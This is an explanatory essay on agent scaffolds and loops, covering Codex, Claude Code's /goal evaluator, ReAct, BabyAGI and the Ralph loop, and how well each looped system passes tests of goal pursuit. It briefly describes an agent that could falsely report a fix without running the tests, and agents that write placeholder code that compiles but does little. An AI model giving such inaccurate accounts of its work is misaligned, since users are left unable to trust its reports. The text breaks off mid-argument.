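# Agent scaffolds: how loops turn next-token predictors into systems that pursue goals

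## What is a next-token predictor, and what is a scaffold?

An agent scaffold is a program that surrounds a language model and turns the text it produces into actions. The language model is a next-token predictor, which takes a text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, or token. The scaffold assembles the model's input, carries out the commands in its output, adds the results to the next input, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for programming. Other scaffolds let a model operate a web browser or search through patient records over many steps.

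Such systems appear to have goals, but the predictor inside them gets its basic abilities from a training procedure that doesn't involve goals. Researchers disagree about how the apparent goals arise from that training.

### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In their running example, a model predicts what follows the phrase "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words for illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

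Developers get a network to produce such numbers by pretraining, a phase in which it works through an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every prediction the training program looks up the token that actually comes next and computes a loss, a number for how poor the prediction was:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

If the next word in the text is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The program then shifts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the process on more text. Large models train on trillions of tokens this way.

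The average loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "all" follows the phrase in 44 percent of cases, the best probability to give it is 0.44. A model that gave "all" the entire probability would incur a very large loss in the other 56 percent. Pretraining therefore favours accurate probabilities for every kind of continuation that people write, including foolish and malicious ones.

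Once the training program has computed the loss, it discards the model's guess and supplies the real token as context for the next prediction, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. The guess never reaches a reader, runs as a command or changes the model's next input, so training never adjusts the weights in response to the effects of the model's text. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a language model with a person whose job is to predict the contents of a manuscript, and who might telephone a librarian at Oxford and ask. The model may be able to explain how to make the call, but it continues to compute probabilities from the text it has been given.

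### Sampling and the context window

A program generates text from a predictor by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the input and running the network again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability that the next word is "the" is 0.77, so the program produces "all the" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about one time in three. The probability of any text under the model is likewise the product of the probabilities of each successive token, and for most long texts that product is tiny.

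The program that draws the tokens has its own settings, such as temperature, a number that divides the network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Always taking the most likely token makes text generic and repetitive. Drawing from the unmodified probabilities often produces strange sentences, because the very rare tokens together hold enough probability to turn up often. So even in plain text generation, what people call a model's behaviour depends partly on a program outside the model.

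The text that the network receives in one call is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text, now commonly tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the temporary values that the network computes from it, but not the weights. A chat program appears to remember a conversation because it sends the earlier exchanges along with each new message, usually after a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not see. The network has no access to earlier messages that the program leaves out. A system that keeps up one course of action over hundreds of calls must therefore connect them through text or files stored outside the network.

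### Base models and post-training

A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It can answer questions, but only as a by-product of predicting text. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good predictor will give a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because the web is full of questions followed by their answers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks also print wrong answers to explain the mistake. A base model may therefore continue "Answer:" with a wrong option and a helpful explanation of why it is wrong, and this can be an excellent prediction. Chan and colleagues found passages of this kind in a public pretraining corpus, including one that demonstrates a common error in applying supply and demand.

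The practical gap between base models and other models is large. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, compared 17 models, and the two base models among them came last. Human graders gave one of these, DeepSeek V3 Base, 2.7 percent on 222 questions. It produced text for every question, but rarely the analysis requested. The prompts and output length limits also differed between the base models and the others, so the figure probably overstates the effect of training alone.

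Developers close the gap by post-training. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages that modern models go through after pretraining:

- Instruction tuning continues next-token training on a special collection of instructions paired with good responses. Only the tokens of the response count toward the loss.
- Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the other.
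- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets problems that have a checkable answer. The model generates its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Here the model's own output enters training, and how it turns out affects the weights.

Developers can turn the same predictor into several quite different products by varying its post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, includes three lines of post-training that start from the base model OLMo 3 7B. One aims at explicit reasoning, another aims at conversation, and the third applies reinforcement learning without instruction tuning first.

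The common claim that a language model "only predicts the next token" is strictly true only of base models, and nearly all the models that companies deploy in 2026 have gone through post-training. A post-trained model still outputs next-token probabilities, and a program still samples from them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that post-training is intended to change which continuations are likely, taking correctness and helpfulness into account. Experiments have to determine how much post-training also leads a model to pursue goals, meaning that its behaviour keeps steering toward one outcome.

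Even without it, a predictor can write as a person with a goal would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) include a short story completed by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but he wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Predicting this text well requires some model of what David is after, yet the same network would continue a story about a loyal David just as readily. The idea that the network need not share its characters' goals goes back to Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern people who want things but don't want anything themselves. The essay calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, and notes that a character can vanish as soon as the scene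 changes. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which compares the two accounts, observes that post-training gives one character, the helpful assistant, a privileged role, while the others come and go. Marks and colleagues regard the assistant as a character of this sort, but they leave open whether a post-trained network also has some agency outside it.

### The scaffold

A predictor with a sampling program produces text and nothing more. For the part that makes the text do something, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a compact formal definition. A scaffold consists of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. Given a model *m*, a task *x* and a starting state, it repeats three steps until *T* signals a stop (the sign ∼ means "drawn at random from", and *t* numbers the rounds):

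$$\text{input}_t = C(\text{state}_t)$$

$$\text{response}_t \sim m(\text{input}_t)$$

$$(\text{observation}_t,\ \text{state}_{t+1}) \sim U(\text{state}_t,\ \text{response}_t,\ x)$$

*C* builds the input by selecting, from the current state, the instructions, descriptions of available tools and portion of the history that the model will receive. The scaffold then samples a response from the model's probability distribution over responses to that input. *U* carries out the response in the environment, collects an observation (such as a file's contents or an error message) and updates the state. *T* determines when to stop. The state contains the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. On this definition, an agent is the pair of model and scaffold.

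The model appears in only one of the three expressions. Everything that lasts from one step to the next is stored in the state. If a run has an objective, someone can write it into the state as a sentence, *C* can copy that sentence into every input, and *T* can test whether the work is done. The weights don't need to contain the objective.

An ordinary chat exchange fits the same scheme, with minimal procedures. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) accordingly treats a single model call with no outside action as the degenerate case of an agent.

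Researchers use these terms differently. Wang and colleagues write "harness" and list "scaffold" as a synonym. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that executes the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops this distinction because the running software keeps rebuilding what was assembled beforehand. In older machine-learning usage, "harness" means a suite for running evaluations, which causes some confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) illustrates the newer sense by quoting Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

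Sources disagree more substantially about how passive a scaffold is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long technical handbook, says that the model does all the reasoning and the harness "does not second-guess model outputs". But many scaffolds do second-guess them. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* lists validation, retries and recovery from failure among a harness's duties, and the procedure *U* in Wang and colleagues' definition can include checks on the output. A scaffold that rejects an attempt and calls for another is selecting among the model's outputs, which changes how often each result appears compared with the model alone.

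Wang and colleagues also measured how much the scaffold matters. They ran five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, under five scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The scaffold, together with its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. When Google's Gemma4-26B answered questions about patient histories too long for its context window, it was right 49 percent of the time under the ZeroClaw scaffold and 77 percent under Codex. On clinical data workflows, such as screening patients for trials, it scored 1 percent or less under both, so a better scaffold evidently could not make up for everything the model lacked.

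These results establish that performance is a property of the model and scaffold together. It is harder to settle whether the pair can have a goal if the weights hold none, and definitions can hide this difficulty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a harness as turning a "stateless text-completion engine" into an agent that is both stateful and goal-directed. The three procedures show that the agent is stateful, because the state persists while the model keeps nothing. They don't show that it is goal-directed. Wang and colleagues' definition mentions a task and a stopping rule, but a thermostat or a batch of scheduled backups could satisfy much of it.

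## How does a loop turn predicted text into action toward a goal?

In an agent loop, unlike in pretraining, each prediction affects the inputs that follow. A program of a few lines is enough to run one:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + objective

repeat at most 50 times:
    response = model(history)
    add response to history
    if response contains no command:
        show response to the user and stop
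    result = run(command in response)
    add result to history
```

In the formal definition's terms, *C* here passes on the whole history, *U* runs the command and records the result, and *T* stops the run when a response contains no command or after 50 rounds. A round is one pass through the loop. Makers of coding agents use "turn" to mean all the rounds between a user's message and the final answer.

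*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex follows this pattern. In each round the model either requests a tool call, which Codex carries out, or writes a message for the user, which ends the turn. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

### A failing test, round by round

Suppose that a small software project contains this Python function, which converts prices to numbers:

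```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.strip("$"))
```

The run below is invented, but a coding agent could easily produce one like it. A function that converts prices to numbers handles "$80" but fails on "$1,250.00", because Python can't convert text with a comma in it to a number. test_prices.py has one test for each case. The user asks the agent to make the tests pass without editing them.

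| Round | Text the model receives | Text the model predicts | What the scaffold does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, objective | `pytest` (the command that runs the tests) | Runs the command in the project folder | One test passes. The other fails with "could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'" |
| 2 | The same, plus the first command and the error | `cat prices.py` (print the file) | Prints the file | The two lines of the function |
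| 3 | The same, plus the function | An edit that changes `strip("$")` to `strip("$,")`, then `pytest` | Changes the file and runs the tests | The same error |
| 4 | The same, plus the edit and the repeated error | An edit to `strip("$").replace(",", "")`, then `pytest` | Changes the file and runs the tests | Both tests pass |
| 5 | The same, plus the passing result | A sentence that reports the fix, with no command | Shows the sentence to the user and stops | Nothing |

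The edit in round 3 fails because Python's `strip` removes characters only from the two ends of a text, and the comma is in the middle. The model's probabilities differ between rounds 3 and 4 only because the input differs:

$$p(\text{edit} \mid \text{objective, function, first error})$$

$$p(\text{edit} \mid \text{objective, function, first error, failed edit, same error})$$

Code repositories and help forums contain many records of a programmer who tries a fix, gets the same error and tries something else. A good predictor should therefore give a different fix a higher probability after the first one has failed. The scaffold runs commands and copies their output into the model's input, which requires no knowledge of Python.

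Bolin shows the corresponding inputs in Codex. Before the user's first message, Codex places a description of the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder and command shell. In his example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model responds with some reasoning and a request to print that file. Codex prints it, then appends the reasoning, the request and the file's contents to the input, with an identifier that ties the output to the request, so the new input begins with an exact copy of the old one.

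### What each part contributes

Repeating the objective in every input keeps the model likely to predict commands relevant to the tests. Without the objective, the model would be more likely to follow an error message with other things people write after one, such as complaints, apologies or forum posts asking for help. Each input also includes the latest result, so the model can predict a step that fits both the objective and the result.

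In the example, the memory outside the model consists of the history and the edited file. Codex sends the whole history with every request, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. To limit the processing this requires, Codex keeps the beginning of the input unchanged so the server can reuse earlier computation. When the history passes a size limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far, a step called compaction. If the shorter list omits a constraint, such as the ban on editing the tests, that constraint no longer affects the predictions.

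The error message in round 1 matters mainly because it came from the Python interpreter. A model that only continued the text could have predicted a test result too, such as "2 passed", which very often follows `pytest`. Running the command replaces a probable result with the actual one, so every later prediction depends on a fact about this project.

Retrying works in the example because the scaffold adds the failure to the input before the next attempt. A scaffold can also retry by sampling another response from the same input. The probabilities then stay the same, so this method relies on chance and on a test to detect success.

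The stopping rule in the short program is weak because it checks only whether a response contains a command. If the model had written in round 3 that the function was now correct, without running the tests, the loop would have ended and the user would have received a false report. The cap of 50 rounds prevents the loop from running forever.

### ReAct

Researchers had this cycle working with base models by 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined it with written reasoning, building on Inner Monologue, a system that fed observations back to a language model controlling a robot. An agent ordinarily chooses from a set *A* of actions that its environment allows. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, adds *L*, the set of all texts:

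$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

An element of *L* is a "thought". It changes nothing in the environment, but it becomes part of the context, so later predictions depend on it. In a thought, the model might split the task into stages, note that one stage is complete, or guess where to look for an object.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. The simulator describes a room and states a task, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet, and the player types actions such as going to a cabinet. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. The prompt started with two games of the same type that people had solved and annotated with thoughts. The new game's description followed, and the model wrote the next line. When the line was an action, the scaffold passed it to the simulator and added the reply to the prompt.

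The model was Google's PaLM-540B, a base model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. It was continuing a document that contained two games in which every step served the stated task, followed by the opening of a third. PaLM solved 70.9 percent of 134 games that were not in its prompts. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, it solved 45 percent at best. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert games for each type of task, solved 37 percent.

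The 70.9 percent is the best result from six sets of prompts. The average, 57 percent, is the fairer estimate of what the method achieves. Even the worst set, at 48 percent, did better than the best results of the two rival methods. PaLM solved 96 percent of the games that involved heating something, but only 41 percent of those that required moving two objects, no more than it managed without thoughts.

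GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, solved 78.4 percent with PaLM's best set of prompts. Yao and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the difference. The gap is ten games, and the two models differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. PaLM's own score is more informative on that question, because a base model with two examples and a loop completed multi-stage household tasks more often than not, with the objective present only as text.

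The content of the thoughts affected the results in these tests. Yao and colleagues also tested a version in which thoughts could only restate the goal and the current stage. Its best set of prompts solved 53 percent of games, and the model often misjudged when a stage was complete. In one failed game, a person deleted a false sentence from a thought and added hints to a later one, and the model then completed the task. This is a single demonstration, but it fits the account of the loop given so far, since editing the text changed what the model did.

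The loop helped less with factual questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, ReAct with a simple search tool answered 27.4 percent correctly, while PaLM reasoning without a tool answered 29.4 percent. Yao and colleagues read 50 failures of each method. Invented facts caused 56 percent of the failures without the tool and none of ReAct's. But 23 percent of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47 percent came from reasoning errors, in which the model often kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that always choosing the most probable token contributed to this repetition.

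In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) dispute the explanation of ReAct's success. They repeated the ALFWorld tests with four newer models, changing only the examples in the prompt, and measured the percentage of games solved. In one variant, they put all the thoughts at the start of each example instead of spreading them among the actions. In another, they took both examples from a different type of household task.

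| Model | Original prompt | Thoughts at the start | Both examples from another type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start improved the scores of three of the four models. Replacing them with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task changed the GPT models' scores only moderately, though Claude 3 Opus fell to 30 percent. Examples of a different task type lowered scores far more, even though the task types share the same rooms and up to 80 percent of their actions. When the prompt contained an example of each of the six types, scores stayed close to the original for the three models that could fit the longer prompt. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating a similar solved example, and that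 their success was not evidence of planning.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 games per variant, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in the last column is too large to be sampling error. The developers had post-trained all four models, so the study doesn't show how a base model such as PaLM would respond to the same changes. With the original prompt, the models also scored well below text-davinci-002's 78.4 percent, which may mean that the prompts suited newer models poorly. The results weaken the claim that interleaved thoughts produce the success, but they don't measure the value of the loop itself, because every variant kept sending actions to the simulator and returning its replies to the model.

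ReAct's prompts gave the model an objective and worked examples of a procedure for reaching similar objectives. Models shown the wrong procedure rarely succeeded. Bolin's inventory of a Codex input lists tools, permissions and instructions but no solved examples. Models presumably now learn in post-training much of what the examples once showed them.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two programs from March 2023 used no worked examples and let the model choose its own tasks. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out with tools such as a web browser and file access. It tracked its progress in notes kept outside the model. The investor Yohei Nakajima built a simpler program around the same idea. The public version has 140 lines, 105 of them code, and Nakajima describes it in *BabyAGI* as a pared-down form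 of his first agent.

The user gives BabyAGI an objective and a first task, and the script then repeats four steps:

1. It sends the first task on the list to the model, which writes a result.
2. It stores the result in a vector database, a store that retrieves texts by similarity of content. According to Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, the script uses these stored results as context for later tasks.
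3. It asks the model for new tasks and adds the answers to the list.
4. It asks the model to put the list in order of priority.

KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) describes the functions that execute, create and prioritise tasks as three agents. Each is a different prompt to a language model, and the program passes text from one to the next.

BabyAGI had an objective and a memory, but unlike the unit-test example, it typically had no outside check on its results. Its instructions name OpenAI's models and the database as the only outside services it needs, so a completed task was typically just text the model had written. A mistaken result went into the database and could shape the next set of tasks. The script also had no test for whether it had reached the objective. Nakajima intended it to run continuously and warned that this could use a large number of paid model calls.

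AutoGPT often stalled, even though its tools gave it contact with the outside world. Early users found that it lost track of its goal, got stuck repeating itself and left work unfinished. Most of the favourable reports concerned jobs such as market research, which GPT-4 could already do with a person prompting it. These reports were informal, and nobody at the time ran a controlled comparison to separate the design's faults from the model's. The repetition resembles what Yao and colleagues had recorded with PaLM. When the history is full of one repeated step, the most probable continuation may well be the same step again, and a program that keeps adding to the history makes this worse. A task list that the model writes for itself helps little, because a model that has lost track of its goal also writes the next tasks.

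### The outer loop

By 2025, coding agents had become much more dependable, and developers began to work on another weakness, that the model could stop before finishing the task. Ronacher (2026) distinguishes two loops in *The Coming Loop*. In the agent loop, the model calls tools until it produces an answer. The harness runs a second loop around the agent loop. When the model stops, the harness checks whether the work is finished. If it isn't, the harness can continue the same session, add a message, start a fresh session with different context, or send the task to another machine.

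The plainest outer loop has no check at all. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley named it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*, and DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates his original example to July 2025. In Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* it is one line of Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
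```

The line reads a prompt from a file, gives it to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats forever. Each pass begins with the same prompt and an empty context window, whatever the model wrote at the end of the previous pass.

Files carry information from one pass to the next. Huntley's project is a new programming language called CURSED, and his prompt tells the agent to read the language's specifications and a list of outstanding work, fix_plan.md. The agent then chooses the most important item, searches the code to see whether it already exists, writes it and runs the tests for that part. Afterwards it updates the list and saves the changes. It also records newly discovered build commands in another file and explains in each test why the test matters, because later passes won't have that reasoning in their context. Huntley recommends one item per pass because, he says,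 output gets worse as the context window fills. Discarding the history every time also removes the record of repeated steps that AutoGPT could get stuck on.

Huntley uses the term "back pressure" for anything that can reject bad code, such as tests, a compiler or a security scanner. BabyAGI lacked this feedback, but adding it didn't make the loop reliable. Huntley sometimes wakes to a code base that no longer compiles, and must either restore an earlier version or write new prompts to repair it. When a search misses existing code, the agent writes the same feature twice. It also tends to write placeholders that compile but do little. An error in his own specifications went unnoticed for a month and wasted much of that month's work.

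Huntley watches the output for bad habits, rewrites the prompt in response and has thrown away the task list several times. So a person does much of the steering between passes, even though the command never stops. Huntley is also an enthusiast reporting on his own project, and he doesn't compare the technique with other ways of working. Still, he expects it to take a new project only about 90 percent of the way, and he wouldn't use it on an existing code base.

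Anthropic later offered a version as a plug-in for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes a stop hook, which is code that runs whenever the model tries to finish. The hook blocks the exit and feeds in the same prompt again, leaving the changed files in place.

In May 2026 Anthropic added a command to Claude Code that supplies the missing check. The user types /goal followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, which serves both as the instruction for the first turn and as the test for ending the run. After each turn, according to Anthropic, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, usually a small and fast one. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

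- If the condition is not yet met, Claude Code starts another turn and passes on the reason as guidance.
- If the condition is met, Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- If the evaluator judges the condition impossible to meet, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

Suppose that in the unit-test run, the model had written after the faulty edit in round 3 that the problem was solved. The agent loop on its own would have stopped there. Under /goal, the evaluator would process the same conversation, including the error from the last test run, and output that the condition wasn't met because one test still fails. The loop would add that output to the model's next input, much as it did with the error message, and work would continue.

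The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what has already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can show have been met, such as a test command finishing without errors, and to state what must not change. If a condition leaves out something the user wanted, the evaluator can accept work that lacks it.

Claude Code also limits how long the loop can run. The user can write a limit into the condition, such as stopping after 20 turns. If the model goes several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code ends the loop and returns control to the user. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of raising a web page's score on Lighthouse, Google's tool for rating web pages, to at least 90 within five tries. It recommends measurable conditions like this because the working model may end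 the loop too early if it has to judge what is good enough.

Ronacher argues that the signal that keeps an outer loop going only has to be useful enough to drive another iteration, even if it isn't objective, and that another model's opinion is often enough. He reports good results where the product is short-lived or easy to verify. He used a loop to translate a software library into another programming language, and he finds loops well suited to experimenting with a program's speed and searching for security flaws. He has had little success with code that he wants to keep. He observes that models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local safeguard, when a better repair would make the failure impossible. An outer loop can add another such safeguard in every iteration, so the program slowly becomes harder to understand while it appears more robust.

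## Does the looped system pursue a goal or only appear to?

A coding agent that keeps working until a condition holds appears to be trying to meet it. In everyday terms, something pursues a goal if it keeps steering toward one outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Philosophers and AI researchers have developed this idea into several more precise tests, which give different results even for a thermostat.

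The tests for goal pursuit are easier to compare on two systems that share a base model. The first makes a single call, in which a program sends the model the faulty price function from the earlier example, with a request to make both of the function's tests pass, and the model returns one continuation. The second runs the same model in a loop. Its prompt begins with two solved repairs, much as PaLM's began with two solved household games, because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions. The scaffold runs the function's tests after each edit and stops when both pass or after 50 rounds.

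### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the resulting view of agents as systems whose behaviour can be usefully understood as trying to optimise an objective. On this view, what happens inside a system doesn't affect whether it counts as an agent.

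The stance works well for the loop. Someone who assumes that its goal is to pass the tests can predict that it will follow a failed edit with another, and that the run will probably end with working code if the repair is within the model's abilities. For the single call, knowing what kind of document the prompt resembles helps more. An expert's work log is likely to continue with a fix, while a forum post may continue with a second user reporting the same problem. Attributing a goal to the expert in the log improves the prediction, but that goal belongs to a character in the text.

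Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with a goal. Its goal is very abstract, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. Treating the thermostat as having a goal also adds little, because a description of the switch predicts its behaviour just as well. The same approach is far more useful for a chess program. Few people could trace the program's calculations, but anyone who can find a strong move can often predict what it will play.

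This stance is liberal enough to count some odd things as goals. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes an AI's motivations as a model that predicts the AI's outputs, and does not claim that a matching mechanism exists inside the AI. One of its examples is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one, so by this standard even a single model call, with no loop, has motivations.

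Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried to make the idea precise by asking how much an objective shortens the description of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would look like an excellent optimiser of water flow.

### Reaching a target despite disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses a physical property as the criterion instead of usefulness to an observer. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 mid-run, the program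 still ends at 1.414. Billiard balls lack this property, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

Flint classifies a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimizing system. A single call to a base model is similar. If someone changes a word halfway through the generated text, the model continues from the changed word, and the text usually does not return to where it was heading.

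The loop does recover if a colleague puts the bug back while the agent is working. The next test run fails, the error goes into the model's input, and a repair becomes a likely continuation again. The target set consists of the project states in which both tests pass. The basin includes many broken versions of the function, but not bugs that the model can't fix or damage to the scaffold. If the colleague puts the bug back after the run ends, the agent doesn't repair it, whereas a thermostat keeps correcting the temperature for as long as it has power.

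The thermostat, together with its heater and room, easily passes this test. A chess program passes with limits. Against a weaker opponent, play tends toward the program's victory from many positions, even if someone interferes by moving a piece mid-game.

### Acting differently if the effects were different

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that determines which action follows which input.

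Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances trade places, and a mouse that pursues cheese starts to choose left. The same experiment can identify the goal. If the mouse changes its choice when the location of the cheese changes, even after the experimenters have cut off everything else that its position or the cheese could influence, then the cheese is what it is after.

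The thermostat alone fails because it would still switch the device on whenever the room was cold, even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts when the consequences of actions change but the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't. They infer that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

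This argument doesn't work for a base model. Pretraining doesn't depend on what the model's text does in the world, so the weights would be the same if the text had different effects. The training process does adapt to a change in the loss, so under this definition the base model and its training together pursue only prediction accuracy.

The loop gives the model information about the consequences of its actions while the weights stay fixed. Suppose the edit command starts appending new text to the file instead of replacing the old text. The next time the agent prints the file, both the old and new text appear in the model's input, and a capable model will probably write a different command. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because they adapt when informed of a change, for instance in words, and a language model can also be informed this way. The model's rule from inputs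 to outputs is the same as before and only the input has changed, but the model and scaffold together now act differently because their actions have different effects.

In practice, a loop may pass this test in some situations and fail it in others. PaLM sometimes got stuck repeating itself. When Verma and colleagues gave models the wrong worked examples, the models rarely succeeded, even though the simulator still returned the result of every action.

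### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) divides what people call optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try many candidates, receives a score for each, and is judged only on the one it keeps. Trying one candidate doesn't affect how good the others are. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. Each decision changes what is possible afterwards, and the full result becomes known only when it's too late to change.

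The thermostat is a controller that doesn't search. A chess program is also a controller in the game, where it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many candidates in its own model of the board. Demski calls this use of search the best known way to build powerful controllers.

A single call produces one text and compares it with no alternative, so seen from outside it does no selecting. A loop can select among attempts, steer a single course of action, or do both, depending on its surroundings. When the scaffold can restore the original files after each failed edit, the attempts are candidates and the test run scores them. When the agent is sending emails or changing a live database, the effects of a bad step remain and limit what later steps can achieve. The same code can therefore select in the first setting and steer in the second, where a failed attempt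 does much more harm.

Demski doesn't think the boundary between selection and control is sharp, and suggests that the terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than types of system. Natural selection, for example, is plainly selection, but it operates continuously on living creatures, as a controller would.

| Test | Single call to a base model | Base model in a loop | Thermostat | Chess program |
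|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does attributing a goal help prediction? | Slightly, mostly for characters in the text | Yes | Yes, but the mechanism predicts as well | Yes, greatly |
| Does it reach a small target set despite disturbance? | No | Yes, within the model's abilities and until the run ends | Yes, together with the heater and room | Yes, against weaker opponents |
| Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | No | Often, through the results in its input | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Only if the change reaches its internal model of the game |
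| Selection or control? | Neither in any clear sense | Selection where steps are reversible, control where they aren't | Control | Control, with selection inside |

The loop counts as pursuing a goal, to some degree, on all the tests that ask a yes-or-no question, while the single call does so at most on the first. To maintain that the loop only appears to pursue a goal, a critic has to require something of its internal structure. Demski quotes such a requirement from an earlier analysis of learned optimisers, which reserves the term "optimizer" for systems that internally search through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented in the system. This definition excludes thermostats, but a loop that restores the files and tries again fits it rather well if the system is the model and scaffold together, because its candidates and its success test can both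 be inspected. The critic's objection then applies only to the model, and nobody needs to claim that the model alone has the goal of passing these tests.

### Where the goal is

The price-function loop's goal could be in four places: the objective in the prompt, the success test, the character whose work the model is continuing, and the weights. An experimenter can change one without changing the others. The outcomes described here are predictions about a thought experiment, except where a study is named.

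Suppose the prompt now asks the model to translate the code's comments into French, and the tests stay the same. The model writes French comments, but the tests keep failing, so the loop never meets its stopping condition and the run ends after 50 rounds. The prompt determined what the agent did and the success test determined when it could stop, so neither contains the whole goal.

Next the experimenter restores the prompt and changes the tests to expect prices in whole cents. After the first run, the model receives an error showing that the test expected 125000 and got 1250.0. The model is then likely to multiply by 100 in its next edit, and the finished function returns cents. The prompt never mentioned cents, so the new target came from the test results.

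For the third change, the prompt presents the work log as a careless programmer's. A base model will then tend to write careless edits, since that is how such a log would continue. If an edit passes the tests, the loop accepts it and the tested outcome is the same as before, though it may take more rounds and the result may well be worse in ways the tests don't cover.

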